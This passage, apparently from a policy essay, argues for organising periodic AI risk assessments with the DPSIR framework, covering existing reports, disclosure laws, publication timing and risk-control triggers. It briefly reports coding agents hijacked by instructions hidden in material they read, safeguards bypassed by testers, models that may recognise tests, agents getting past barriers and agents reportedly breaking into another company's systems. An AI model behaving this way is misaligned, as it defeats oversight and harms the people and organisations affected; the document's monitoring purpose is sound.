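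Accurate instruments can give a false picture if people know the monitoring schedule in advance. Many American monitors measured particles only once every six days, on a published schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days, and found that pollution was about 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the temporary reductions. The average difference was small, and it mattered most in cities close to exceeding the legal limit.

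The release of a new AI model resembles a day when officials monitor air pollution. The developer tests the model and publishes the results, but may then change its instructions, give it access to more tools or relax a safeguard. The published score can therefore be accurate for a version that customers no longer use. Computer logs could help to track the system after these changes, because software can continuously and at little cost record what agents do. But the developer usually controls the logs and can decide what to keep, much as local officials controlled the older air monitors.

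### Checks that exposed the errors

Most of these errors were discovered when someone measured the same thing in another way. Researchers tested diesel cars on the road, Zou used satellites to measure air pollution, and Watson and Pauly compared catches with ocean conditions. The people being monitored had little or no influence over the new measurements.

For released AI models, outside testers could buy access through ordinary customer accounts, so that the developer could not easily give them a special version. They could also hide test tasks among routine work, so that the model would be less likely to recognise the test. An agency could then report a ratio like the ICCT's comparison of vehicle emissions on the road with the legal limit. For example, if agents broke an important instruction twice in 1,000 tasks in the developer's tests and ten times in 1,000 similar tasks in normal use,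 the ratio would be 5. The tasks have to be similar because a high ratio might otherwise mean only that customers gave agents harder work than the developer did.

Inspections are harder to prepare for when their timing is unpredictable. Suppose a developer's rules require a person to approve certain actions by its agents, but staff skip the check on 10% of days. An inspector who announces 20 visits may never see a violation. With 20 unannounced visits on randomly chosen days, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. The content of a test can be unpredictable too. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it might require extra tests to look for similar software.

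Checking with a second method can also go wrong. Readings from the South Pole station delayed confirmation of the ozone hole, and the 1986 research survey made the overestimate of northern cod worse. When two methods disagree, averaging their results can hide the problem. The average of the satellite's 180 units and the station's 300 would have been 240, which would have raised much less concern than the satellite's reading alone.

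Averaging two estimates makes sense when both methods have small random errors. When one method may be faulty, an agency should publish both results, say that they disagree, and look for the cause. Fisheries and Oceans Canada recently found such a disagreement in its cod data. Fishermen were catching more cod but not returning more of the tags that scientists had attached to fish, so the tags implied less fishing than the catch reports and surveys did. The department left tagging data from 2020 onwards out of its model, but it disclosed the decision and called for further investigation.

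NASA could correct its ozone record because it had kept the flagged readings. Its scientists added new profiles for low ozone and reprocessed the data. AI evaluators should likewise keep complete records of all their test runs, including those they discard, and record the model version and available tools for each. If they later discover that an apparent technical fault was an agent getting past a barrier, they can search the old records for other cases and correct the trend, which they could not do from the scores alone.

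## How AI assessments are organised now and what DPSIR would change

Several organisations already publish broad assessments of AI. None of them uses DPSIR, but an agency writing a DPSIR report could fit much of what they collect under the five headings. The case for DPSIR therefore depends on what switching to it would add.

### Four existing assessments

The International AI Safety Report began at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led a team of more than 30 writers, who had full control of the content. Countries and international organisations nominated advisers to comment on drafts. The three chapters cover what AI can do, what risks it poses, and how people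 can manage those risks. The report divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks", such as effects on jobs, and makes no policy recommendations. This edition focuses on risks from the most capable systems and drops some subjects covered in the first, including bias, privacy and environmental effects.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year is too slow for the field. In October 2025 they therefore added *First key update* (2025), on capabilities. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), on safeguards and risk management, followed in November.

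The United Nations panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. It covers benefits as well as risks but leaves out military uses, which are outside its mandate. The findings fall into seven domains:

- AI science and its likely direction
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
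- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including whether time saved on individual tasks will add up to growth in the whole economy and how far AI raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic. The panel plans shorter briefs on urgent subjects, and its next annual report is due to inform a second meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

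Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, whose report cites the Safety Report for several claims. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent groups would be.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) resembles a statistical yearbook. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has published the Index since 2017, under a steering committee of academics and industry experts. The ninth edition, from April 2026, has chapters on research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), its central message is that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to measure and manage it.

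The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, mainly presents the Institute's own measurements. The first edition, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests of more than 30 AI systems. It covers agents, dangerous capabilities, safeguards, loss of control, effects on society and open-source models. The Institute doesn't name the models or companies it tested, so readers can follow the general trend but cannot tell which developer is responsible for a bad result. It plans regular editions and posts newer findings in between. In the first edition, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months, and by May 2026 the Institute was reporting a faster rate.

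### The evidence dilemma

The Safety Report and the UN panel both describe an "evidence dilemma" between acting on weak evidence and waiting too long, which arises because AI changes faster than researchers can study its effects on society. Bengio and colleagues point out that acting too early can entrench ineffective or even harmful measures. The UN panel puts more weight on the danger of waiting.

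A two-year study of how AI agents affect hospitals may describe a technology that hospitals have stopped using, even if the researchers do everything right.

DPSIR cannot remove this dilemma, but it shows that it is worse in some categories than in others. Testers can measure a new model's capabilities within weeks, while evidence of harm may take years to appear. A government can start with precautions that are useful anyway, such as hospital backups, and wait for stronger evidence before taking a drastic step like banning a useful model. This approach helps less with dangers for which nobody has a cheap defence, such as a new pathogen or an AI system that its developers can no longer stop.

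### Sorting their findings into five categories

Sorting a small sample of findings into the DPSIR categories illustrates what the framework would change. The sample is the seven "key developments" at the front of the Safety Report and the seven "main takeaways" in the UN report, one for each domain. Using both lists in full avoids picking findings to suit DPSIR. Each item counts once under every category it describes. Neither report's writers have endorsed the sorting.

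| Category | Safety Report (7 items) | UN panel (7 items) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 0 | 1 | Competition between companies and between countries |
| Pressures | 5 | 4 | At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week |
| State | 0 | 3 | People find it harder to agree on basic facts |
| Impacts | 0 | 1 | Serious harm, including deaths, linked to companion chatbots |
| Responses | 3 | 5 | 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 |

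One further item, on the techniques developers use to improve models after their initial training, belongs on the link between drivers and pressures.

Most of the entries fall under pressures and responses, and few fall under drivers, state or impacts. Every measurement in the 14 items concerns a pressure or a response. The three entries under state are general statements, such as that the benefits of AI depend on skills and infrastructure. The figures for responses count companies with safety frameworks and types of governance instrument, so they measure how widely responses have been adopted, not how well they work.

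Another person could sort some items differently. The table treats two items about the difficulty of testing AI as weaknesses in the response. They could instead count as part of the state, because testers' ability to spot a dangerous model helps people keep control. The state category would then have five entries instead of three, though pressures would still have the most.

An empty row also doesn't prove that the writers lack the information. The Safety Report's list covers what changed in a year, which favours fast-moving subjects like capability. A chart later in the UN report does cover a driver, the capital spending of large cloud companies, which rises from roughly $150 billion in 2023 to a projected $770 billion in 2026. The shortage of information about impacts is more serious. Bengio and colleagues write that criminals' use of AI for scams and blackmail is well documented, but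 that systematic data on how common and severe the harm is remain limited.

Sorting also brings together findings that the original order separates. Bengio and colleagues discuss cyberattacks in their chapter on risks, and society's resilience in their chapter on risk management. They say it is uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. On a DPSIR page about cyberattacks, the pressure row could include a UN figure showing that the best models reproduced known software flaws in 83.1% of tasks in one standard test, up from 22.6% a year earlier. The state row would need a measurement to compare with it, such as how quickly hospitals install fixes. If that row were blank, readers would see which measurement might help settle whether attackers or defenders benefit more.

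DPSIR has no heading for benefits, which are the main subject of two of the UN panel's seven takeaways, so an agency would have to report them separately. The five categories also do not include forecasts. The Safety Report contains four scenarios for 2030, developed by the OECD, that range from stagnation to faster progress. The European Environment Agency solves this by adding an outlook to each of its briefings, and an AI agency could do the same.

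### Other ways to analyse the same risk

Several risk management methods from other fields could be alternatives to DPSIR. The table applies them to the AI-assisted attack on hospitals.

| Method | Question it answers best | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|
| DPSIR | How is the whole problem changing, and what is anyone doing about it? | Trends in attackers' tools, hospital defences, lost care and policy |
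| Hazard, exposure and vulnerability | Who would suffer most, and why? | Frequency of attacks, hospitals that rely on digital records, damage per attack |
| Bow-tie diagram | What stands between a cause and a disaster? | Barriers against a break-in, and measures that limit the damage afterwards |
| Risk register | Who has to do what? | One line with a score, a responsible official and a deadline |
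| Safety case | Is this system safe enough for this use? | An argument, with evidence, that a particular agent will not help criminals attack hospitals |

Disaster researchers often divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Suppose 600 hospitals rely on digital records, criminals attack each of them once every two years on average, and the average attack costs 0.06 days of care because most attacks fail:

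expected loss = 600 × 0.5 × 0.06 = 18 days a year

If another 200 hospitals give up paper records, the expected loss rises to 24 days, even though the criminals and the defences are the same as before. DPSIR puts both reliance on digital records and the quality of defences under state, so an agency has to report them separately to show that the rise comes from greater reliance. The formula leaves out why attacks become more common and what governments do about them.

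Rare catastrophes are a bigger problem for DPSIR, because most of its indicators are totals or averages, which don't show whether different problems occur in the same places. Suppose 10% of hospitals have no usable backups and 10% cannot work on paper. If the two problems are unrelated, about 1% of hospitals have both. If they affect the same hospitals, 10% have both, and a large attack could be far worse.

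A bow-tie diagram makes such combinations easier to see. It has an unwanted event in the middle, here a break-in, with possible causes on the left, consequences on the right and barriers along the lines between them. An analyst can draw one without waiting for data from a disaster. But the diagram can make a system look safer than it is if the barriers share a weakness. Three independent barriers that each fail 10% of the time together let through one attack in 1,000. If the same AI agent runs all three, and attackers hijack it in 1% of attacks, about 11 in 1,000 get through. Hijacking is a realistic worry, because the UN panel reports that attackers made widely used coding agents run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in material the agents read.

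Risk registers are good for assigning work, but their scores can rank rare catastrophes too low. Many organisations rate each risk's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A simultaneous attack on fifty hospitals might score 5 (1 × 5), the same as junk emails that waste a little staff time (5 × 1), so an official who went by score would give them the same priority.

For a single AI system, a safety case is much more useful than DPSIR. Its writer must state what would make the system safe enough for a particular use and support each step of the argument with evidence. One step might be that the model's safeguards stop criminals from getting help. The AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but the effort required varied widely. Its experts needed 10 minutes to get prohibited answers about biology from one model and more than seven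 hours to get them from another, and the two models were released six months apart. A developer relying on the second result would have to explain why criminals would not spend seven hours trying.

Like a combined risk score, an average across models can hide the result that matters most. If nine models resist for seven hours and a tenth for ten minutes, the average is 6.3 hours, but criminals will use the tenth. A DPSIR report should therefore print the weakest result next to the average. The report would still come too late for some decisions. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a system. A company deciding whether to continue a training run needs evidence about that run, and national trends are of little use to it.

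These methods can supply material for a DPSIR report. For example, an agency could report, as a response indicator, the share of widely used models for which independent reviewers have accepted a safety case. Bow-tie diagrams could help the agency decide which barriers to measure.

### The case against changing

Editors of the existing assessments could reasonably say that they don't need DPSIR. The Safety Report's three chapters already cover pressures, possible impacts and responses, and the last chapter has a section on making society more resilient. The UN panel has its own chain, from AI technology through access, adoption and diffusion to economic outcomes. That chain is better than DPSIR for assessing which countries and companies will benefit, because it includes the costs and skills that determine whether access leads to useful work.

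This objection is largely right about the existing reports. Their editors could fill the biggest gap by adding a table of state indicators, without renaming any chapters. DPSIR would still be useful as a checklist, because editors could use it to look for the missing category in every edition. The argument for using it as the main structure is stronger for an agency designing a monitoring programme from scratch, because the agency must decide what to measure and has no existing chapters to keep.

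Another objection, which Maxim and colleagues raised about environmental chains, is that the arrows play down uncertainty. This could happen with AI too, since a chain from better models to a pandemic would contain one measured link and several guesses. The measurement comes from the AI Security Institute, which asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a laboratory procedure with viruses. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who had only the internet, with a range of 2.8 to 7.9. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. But writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, and the UN panel lists the true extent of the biological weapons risk among its evidence gaps.

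An agency using DPSIR can avoid overstating what is known about causal links by marking each link as measured, estimated or unknown, and by leaving out numbers for the unknown ones. If it will not do that, it should use the categories as plain headings and draw no arrows. The present structure has the same problem, because a chapter on capabilities followed by one on risks also implies that the first leads to the second, and it gives readers no specific link to question.

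Relabelling also takes time that writers could spend on better evidence. The 14 items in the exercise produced 23 entries, some debatable. In a report with hundreds of findings and dozens of contributors, arguments about labels could take weeks. New chapters would also make it harder to compare editions, which matters most for a long-running series like the AI Index.

Publishers can mostly avoid this problem by keeping their chapters and giving each finding a DPSIR tag in an online table that readers can sort. They could first try this on a sample of 50 findings, with two editors tagging each one separately. If the editors disagreed on a third of the findings, the tag definitions would need more work. If clearer definitions did not help, publishers should drop the idea.

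## Running a periodic assessment of AI risk

An agency that ran a DPSIR assessment of AI year after year would need data that companies cannot simply withhold and a timetable that suits both indicators that change quickly and those that change slowly. It would also need protection from the people it reports on, and at least a few decisions would have to depend on its figures.

### What developers must report

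Companies hold most of the data on AI systems, so an agency's figures on pressures depend heavily on what the law requires those companies to disclose. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers frontier models (general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations) and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). At the federal level, companies are starting to adopt a self-regulatory framework set out by President Trump, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity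 incident notices*.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Their developers must notify the Commission, evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers who sign it send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, but they need to publish summaries of these only where this helps to manage the risk.

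The table summarizes the main duties. The New York entries follow the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the DPSIR column is illustrative.

| Duty | Where | DPSIR category | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe how the company assesses and reduces severe risks | EU, California, New York | Response (adoption) | The public in the two states, with redactions; mainly the AI Office in the EU |
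| Report on each new model and its risks | EU, California, New York | Pressure | As above |
| Summarise risks from the company's internal use of its models, normally every three months | California, New York | Pressure | State officials |
| Report serious incidents | EU, California, New York | Mostly impact | Officials; the two states also produce anonymised yearly summaries |
| Name the company's main owners | New York | Driver | The New York oversight office |

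Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, and 72 hours in New York. The European code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Few events qualify in New York. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

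California's threshold is also high. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the state said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Most of those agents ran on an unreleased research model, according to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026). The quarterly summaries of internal use might have mentioned the risk beforehand, but the public could not have read them.

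Schwab and colleagues cite Gomez and colleagues (2026), who compared SB 53 and the EU Act and found no duty to report near misses. There is also no way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. If ten companies each lost a little data to the same kind of agent, officials might not see the pattern.

The duties also leave other gaps in the five categories. No developer has to report how many agents it runs or how often they break instructions, so the pressure data cover what a model might do but not how much people use it. The only driver the duties cover is ownership. The state category is empty because all the duties fall on developers, so the agency would have to rely on health ministries and its own surveys. The reports may also be hard to compare, since SB 53 does not prescribe particular standards for the disclosures, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

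Some of this may change. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reported on 16 November that the state's attorney general considered the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". Two days later, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown. These are still proposals. The governor had already signed two laws that set up a framework for independent verification bodies and a register of AI auditors.

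*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policies. By that standard, the law's most serious omission is near misses. If companies must report incidents only after deaths or a billion dollars of damage, the law will produce little evidence until it is too late to prevent that harm.

The agency's access to the confidential reports would depend on what kind of body it was. New York's office may pass incident reports to other government bodies, and Narayan proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. A university institute would not qualify. A public agency could at least publish totals based on reports that outsiders cannot see.

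### How often to publish

Since AI data go stale at different speeds, one interval for every indicator would be wasteful for some and far too long for others. An agency can choose an interval by deciding how badly a published figure may understate the present one just before its replacement comes out:

longest interval = doubling time × log₂(acceptable factor) − time needed to publish

If the acceptable factor is 2, the logarithm is 1, so the interval between measurements is the doubling time minus the time taken to publish. If publishing takes a month, time horizons that double every 3.6 months need new tests every 2.6 months, and chip capacity that doubles every nine months needs a new estimate every eight months. A quarterly bulletin on capabilities and a half-yearly one on chips would be close enough. Hospital defences and employment change more slowly, so yearly figures would be enough.

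After a major model release or a serious incident, the agency could publish a short update within two weeks instead of waiting for the next bulletin, and revise only the affected indicators. A full annual report would then bring the five categories together. New York's first yearly summary is not due until 2028, so by itself it would be a poor source of warnings about 2027.

Changing a definition between editions can create a false trend. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must reassess its definitions of frontier models and developers every year (Davis Polk, 2025). Suppose 40 models met the old definition and had 30 incidents. If the state raised the computing threshold so that only 15 models still qualified, and those 15 had 18 incidents, reported incidents would fall by 40% even though nothing had become safer.

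The agency can join the two series with an overlap, as it would when replacing a saturated test, but each join adds error. If each join had an independent error of about 10%, five joins would give an error of about 22%. Yearly revisions would therefore soon make long trends unreliable, and each revision would also double the work.

Never changing the definition also has a drawback. According to the text of SB 53 reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. A fixed computing threshold would miss those models. The agency could keep a small core of indicators unchanged for ten years and revise the others every three years.

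### Keeping the series alive

Governments can also end a data series. The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has collected emissions data from about 8,000 large facilities and suppliers, starting with figures for 2010. In September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to end reporting for most of them and to suspend it until 2034 for most of the oil and gas industry. The agency argued that no law required it to collect the data, except from oil and gas. An AI programme that existed only at an agency's discretion would be just as vulnerable to a change of government.

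The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) announced in May 2025 that it would stop updating its database of American weather and climate disasters that each cost at least $1 billion. The database covered 1980 to 2024. Climate Central, a nonprofit, hired the scientist who had led the work and relaunched the database that October.

A nonprofit was able to rescue the disaster database because it could compile losses from other organisations' data. The emissions programme relies on reports from power stations, which only a government can compel, so a nonprofit could not have rescued it in the same way. Much the same applies to monitoring AI. If a government stopped publishing estimates of chip sales, Epoch AI could continue its own, but nobody outside government could replace compulsory reports on models that companies use only internally.

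Some environmental series have been better protected. A treaty protocol secured money for Europe's acid rain monitoring, and the European Environment Agency's founding regulation requires it to publish a report every five years. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, budget cuts interrupted the carbon dioxide record for part of 1964. Since the 1970s, the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and NOAA have each measured carbon dioxide there, so the record no longer depends on one budget.

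An AI agency could combine these protections, with a legal duty to publish on a fixed date, funding outside the yearly budget, and a second institution, preferably abroad, that keeps copies of the data and methods. New York already does part of this by requiring large developers to pay the costs of its oversight office, in shares set by the state. But a levy can make an agency reluctant to lose the companies that pay it, so the law should fix the formula. A funded agency also needs time to build expertise. The New York office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

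Independence from companies is harder because so few people have the relevant skills. Since *Trust but Verify* was published, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the paper, but an agency would need rules on financial interests and on how soon its staff may join a company they have tested.

### Pairing risks with controls

Even a well-protected report may change nothing unless someone has agreed in advance how to respond to a given reading. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose a way for AI developers to do this, starting with a risk tolerance, the level of risk a developer commits not to exceed. They think regulators should set this level through a democratic process, as in aviation, where the US standard allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight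 hours.

The developer then chooses two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of the risk, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well the precautions work, such as how many times a month users get around the safeguards. Each KRI threshold is paired with a KCI threshold that the controls must meet if the risk reaches the KRI threshold. Setting any two of the risk tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determines the third.

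In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. The developer must then protect the model at "security level 3" to keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1%. A developer that can't meet the control threshold must pause development until it can.

In DPSIR terms, KRIs mostly measure pressures, and KCIs measure whether a response works. Campos and colleagues also want developers to monitor changes outside the company, such as growing use of language models for cybercrime. They wrote for developers, so their controls are measures a company can take. An agency could extend the method to the state of society, because the same model is less dangerous to a well-defended hospital than to a poorly defended one.

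### From a reading to an action

Suppose a government tolerates at most a 1% chance a year that criminals will use a certain AI model to shut down fifty hospitals at once. Its analysts use this formula, with numbers invented for illustration:

annual risk = attempts × share that gets past the safeguards × success rate × chance that a break-in spreads

Strictly, this gives the expected number of disasters, which is close to the probability when both are small. The analysts assume 20 attempts a year and a 1 in 20 chance that a successful break-in spreads to fifty hospitals. These numbers multiply to 1, so the risk is the share of attempts that gets past the safeguards times the model's success rate. The required pairs follow from the 1% limit.

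| Model's success rate in test attacks (KRI) | Share of attempts the safeguards must block (KCI) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 20% | 95% |
| 40% | 97.5% |

The sequence from reading to action might then be:

1. In March, testers find a success rate of 20%, and the safeguards block 96% of attempts. The risk is 20% × 4% = 0.8%, so nothing follows.
2. In June the developer prepares a new version, and the planned release prompts a new test. The success rate is 34%, with a range up to 40%. The agency uses the upper end, because Campos and colleagues recommend tests that give an upper bound. The safeguards still block 96%, so the risk is 1.6%.
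3. The trigger requires the developer to limit the model's hacking functions to vetted customers from the day of release. It also requires the health ministry to have hospitals check their backups within 14 days.
4. In August, testers find that improved safeguards block 98%. The risk is back to 0.8%, and the developer may lift the limit.

Better defences could have achieved the same reduction. If hospitals had halved the chance that a break-in spreads by separating their networks, the risk in June would have been 0.8% even with the old safeguards.

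Step 3 assumes a legal power to restrict a model. California's governor has only recently proposed such a power for emergencies. New York's law offers a weaker route. It requires large developers to define thresholds in their own safety frameworks, and lets the attorney general seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its framework. The attorney general could therefore enforce a trigger that a developer had written into its framework. But the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any developer large enough to be covered.

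### Objections to triggers

Critics can fairly call the thresholds arbitrary. If criminals made 60 attempts a year instead of 20, the risk in March would have been 2.4%, and the agency would have done nothing. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that establishing quantitative links between capabilities and risks "remains challenging".

Governments already act on debatable limits elsewhere, such as the chemical limits behind critical loads. Without a threshold, officials would still have to choose a limit, but only after seeing the result and hearing from those who stood to lose. This argument for setting thresholds in advance is strong enough to justify cheap precautions. It is weaker for a halt to development, where a wrong assumption could waste billions of dollars or let a disaster happen. For drastic steps, crossing the threshold should start an urgent review with a fixed deadline, and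 a named official should make the decision.

The other danger is that people will change a threshold once it becomes inconvenient. Canada set its 1989 cod quota at almost twice the level its own policy implied. New York's law lets a developer revise its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A developer about to cross a threshold could use this provision to raise the threshold.

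The agency could reduce the temptation by freezing a threshold whenever the latest reading is above or close to it. After any change, it could publish what the old threshold would have required. An elected government should still be able to overrule a trigger, because the formula behind it may be wrong, but the government should have to publish its reasons so that voters can see who took the risk.

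Using more triggers also produces more false alarms. If ten independent triggers each had a 10% chance of a false alarm in a year, at least one would go off falsely in 65% of years (1 − 0.9^10). The first response to most triggers should therefore be inexpensive.

### A sample set of indicators

The following set is an illustration, with invented intervals and triggers that no agency has adopted. Using some of its sources would require new legal powers.

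| Indicator | Category | Source | Interval | Main weakness | Trigger and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' spending on computing | Driver | Company accounts; Epoch AI | Half-yearly | Much of it is estimated | Growth rate doubles: agency expands its testing budget |
| Agent tasks per day | Pressure | Developers' logs, under a new duty | Quarterly | Tasks differ in size | Tenfold rise in a year: inspectors review how companies supervise agents |
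| Time horizon of the best public model | Pressure | METR | Quarterly and at major releases | Mostly software tasks | Passes 40 hours: agency reviews its other capability thresholds |
| Success rate in standard test attacks | Pressure | Independent testers | Before each major release | Models may recognise the test | Reaches 40%: safeguards must block 97.5% of attempts |
| Near misses with severe potential harm | Pressure | Developers, under a new duty | Within 72 hours | More reports may mean better reporting | Any case: independent review within two weeks |
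| Median days hospitals take to install urgent fixes | State | Automated checks of a random sample | Half-yearly | Misses attacks that trick staff | Above 14 days: ministry sends technical help |
| Share of hospitals that can work three days without digital records | State | Unannounced exercises | Yearly | Exercises are costly, so samples are small | Below 80%: ministry pays for drills and backups |
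| Days of hospital care lost to cyberattacks | Impact | Hospital records | Quarterly | AI's part is hard to establish | Doubles in a year: investigators examine the largest cases |
| Employment gap for young workers in exposed occupations | Impact | Payroll data | Yearly | Does not show the cause | Widens two years running: government funds a study of causes and a retraining trial |
| Share of misuse attempts that safeguards block | Response (effect) | Independent testers | Quarterly and before each major release | Criminals may try harder than testers | Below the level the test attacks require: developer limits access |
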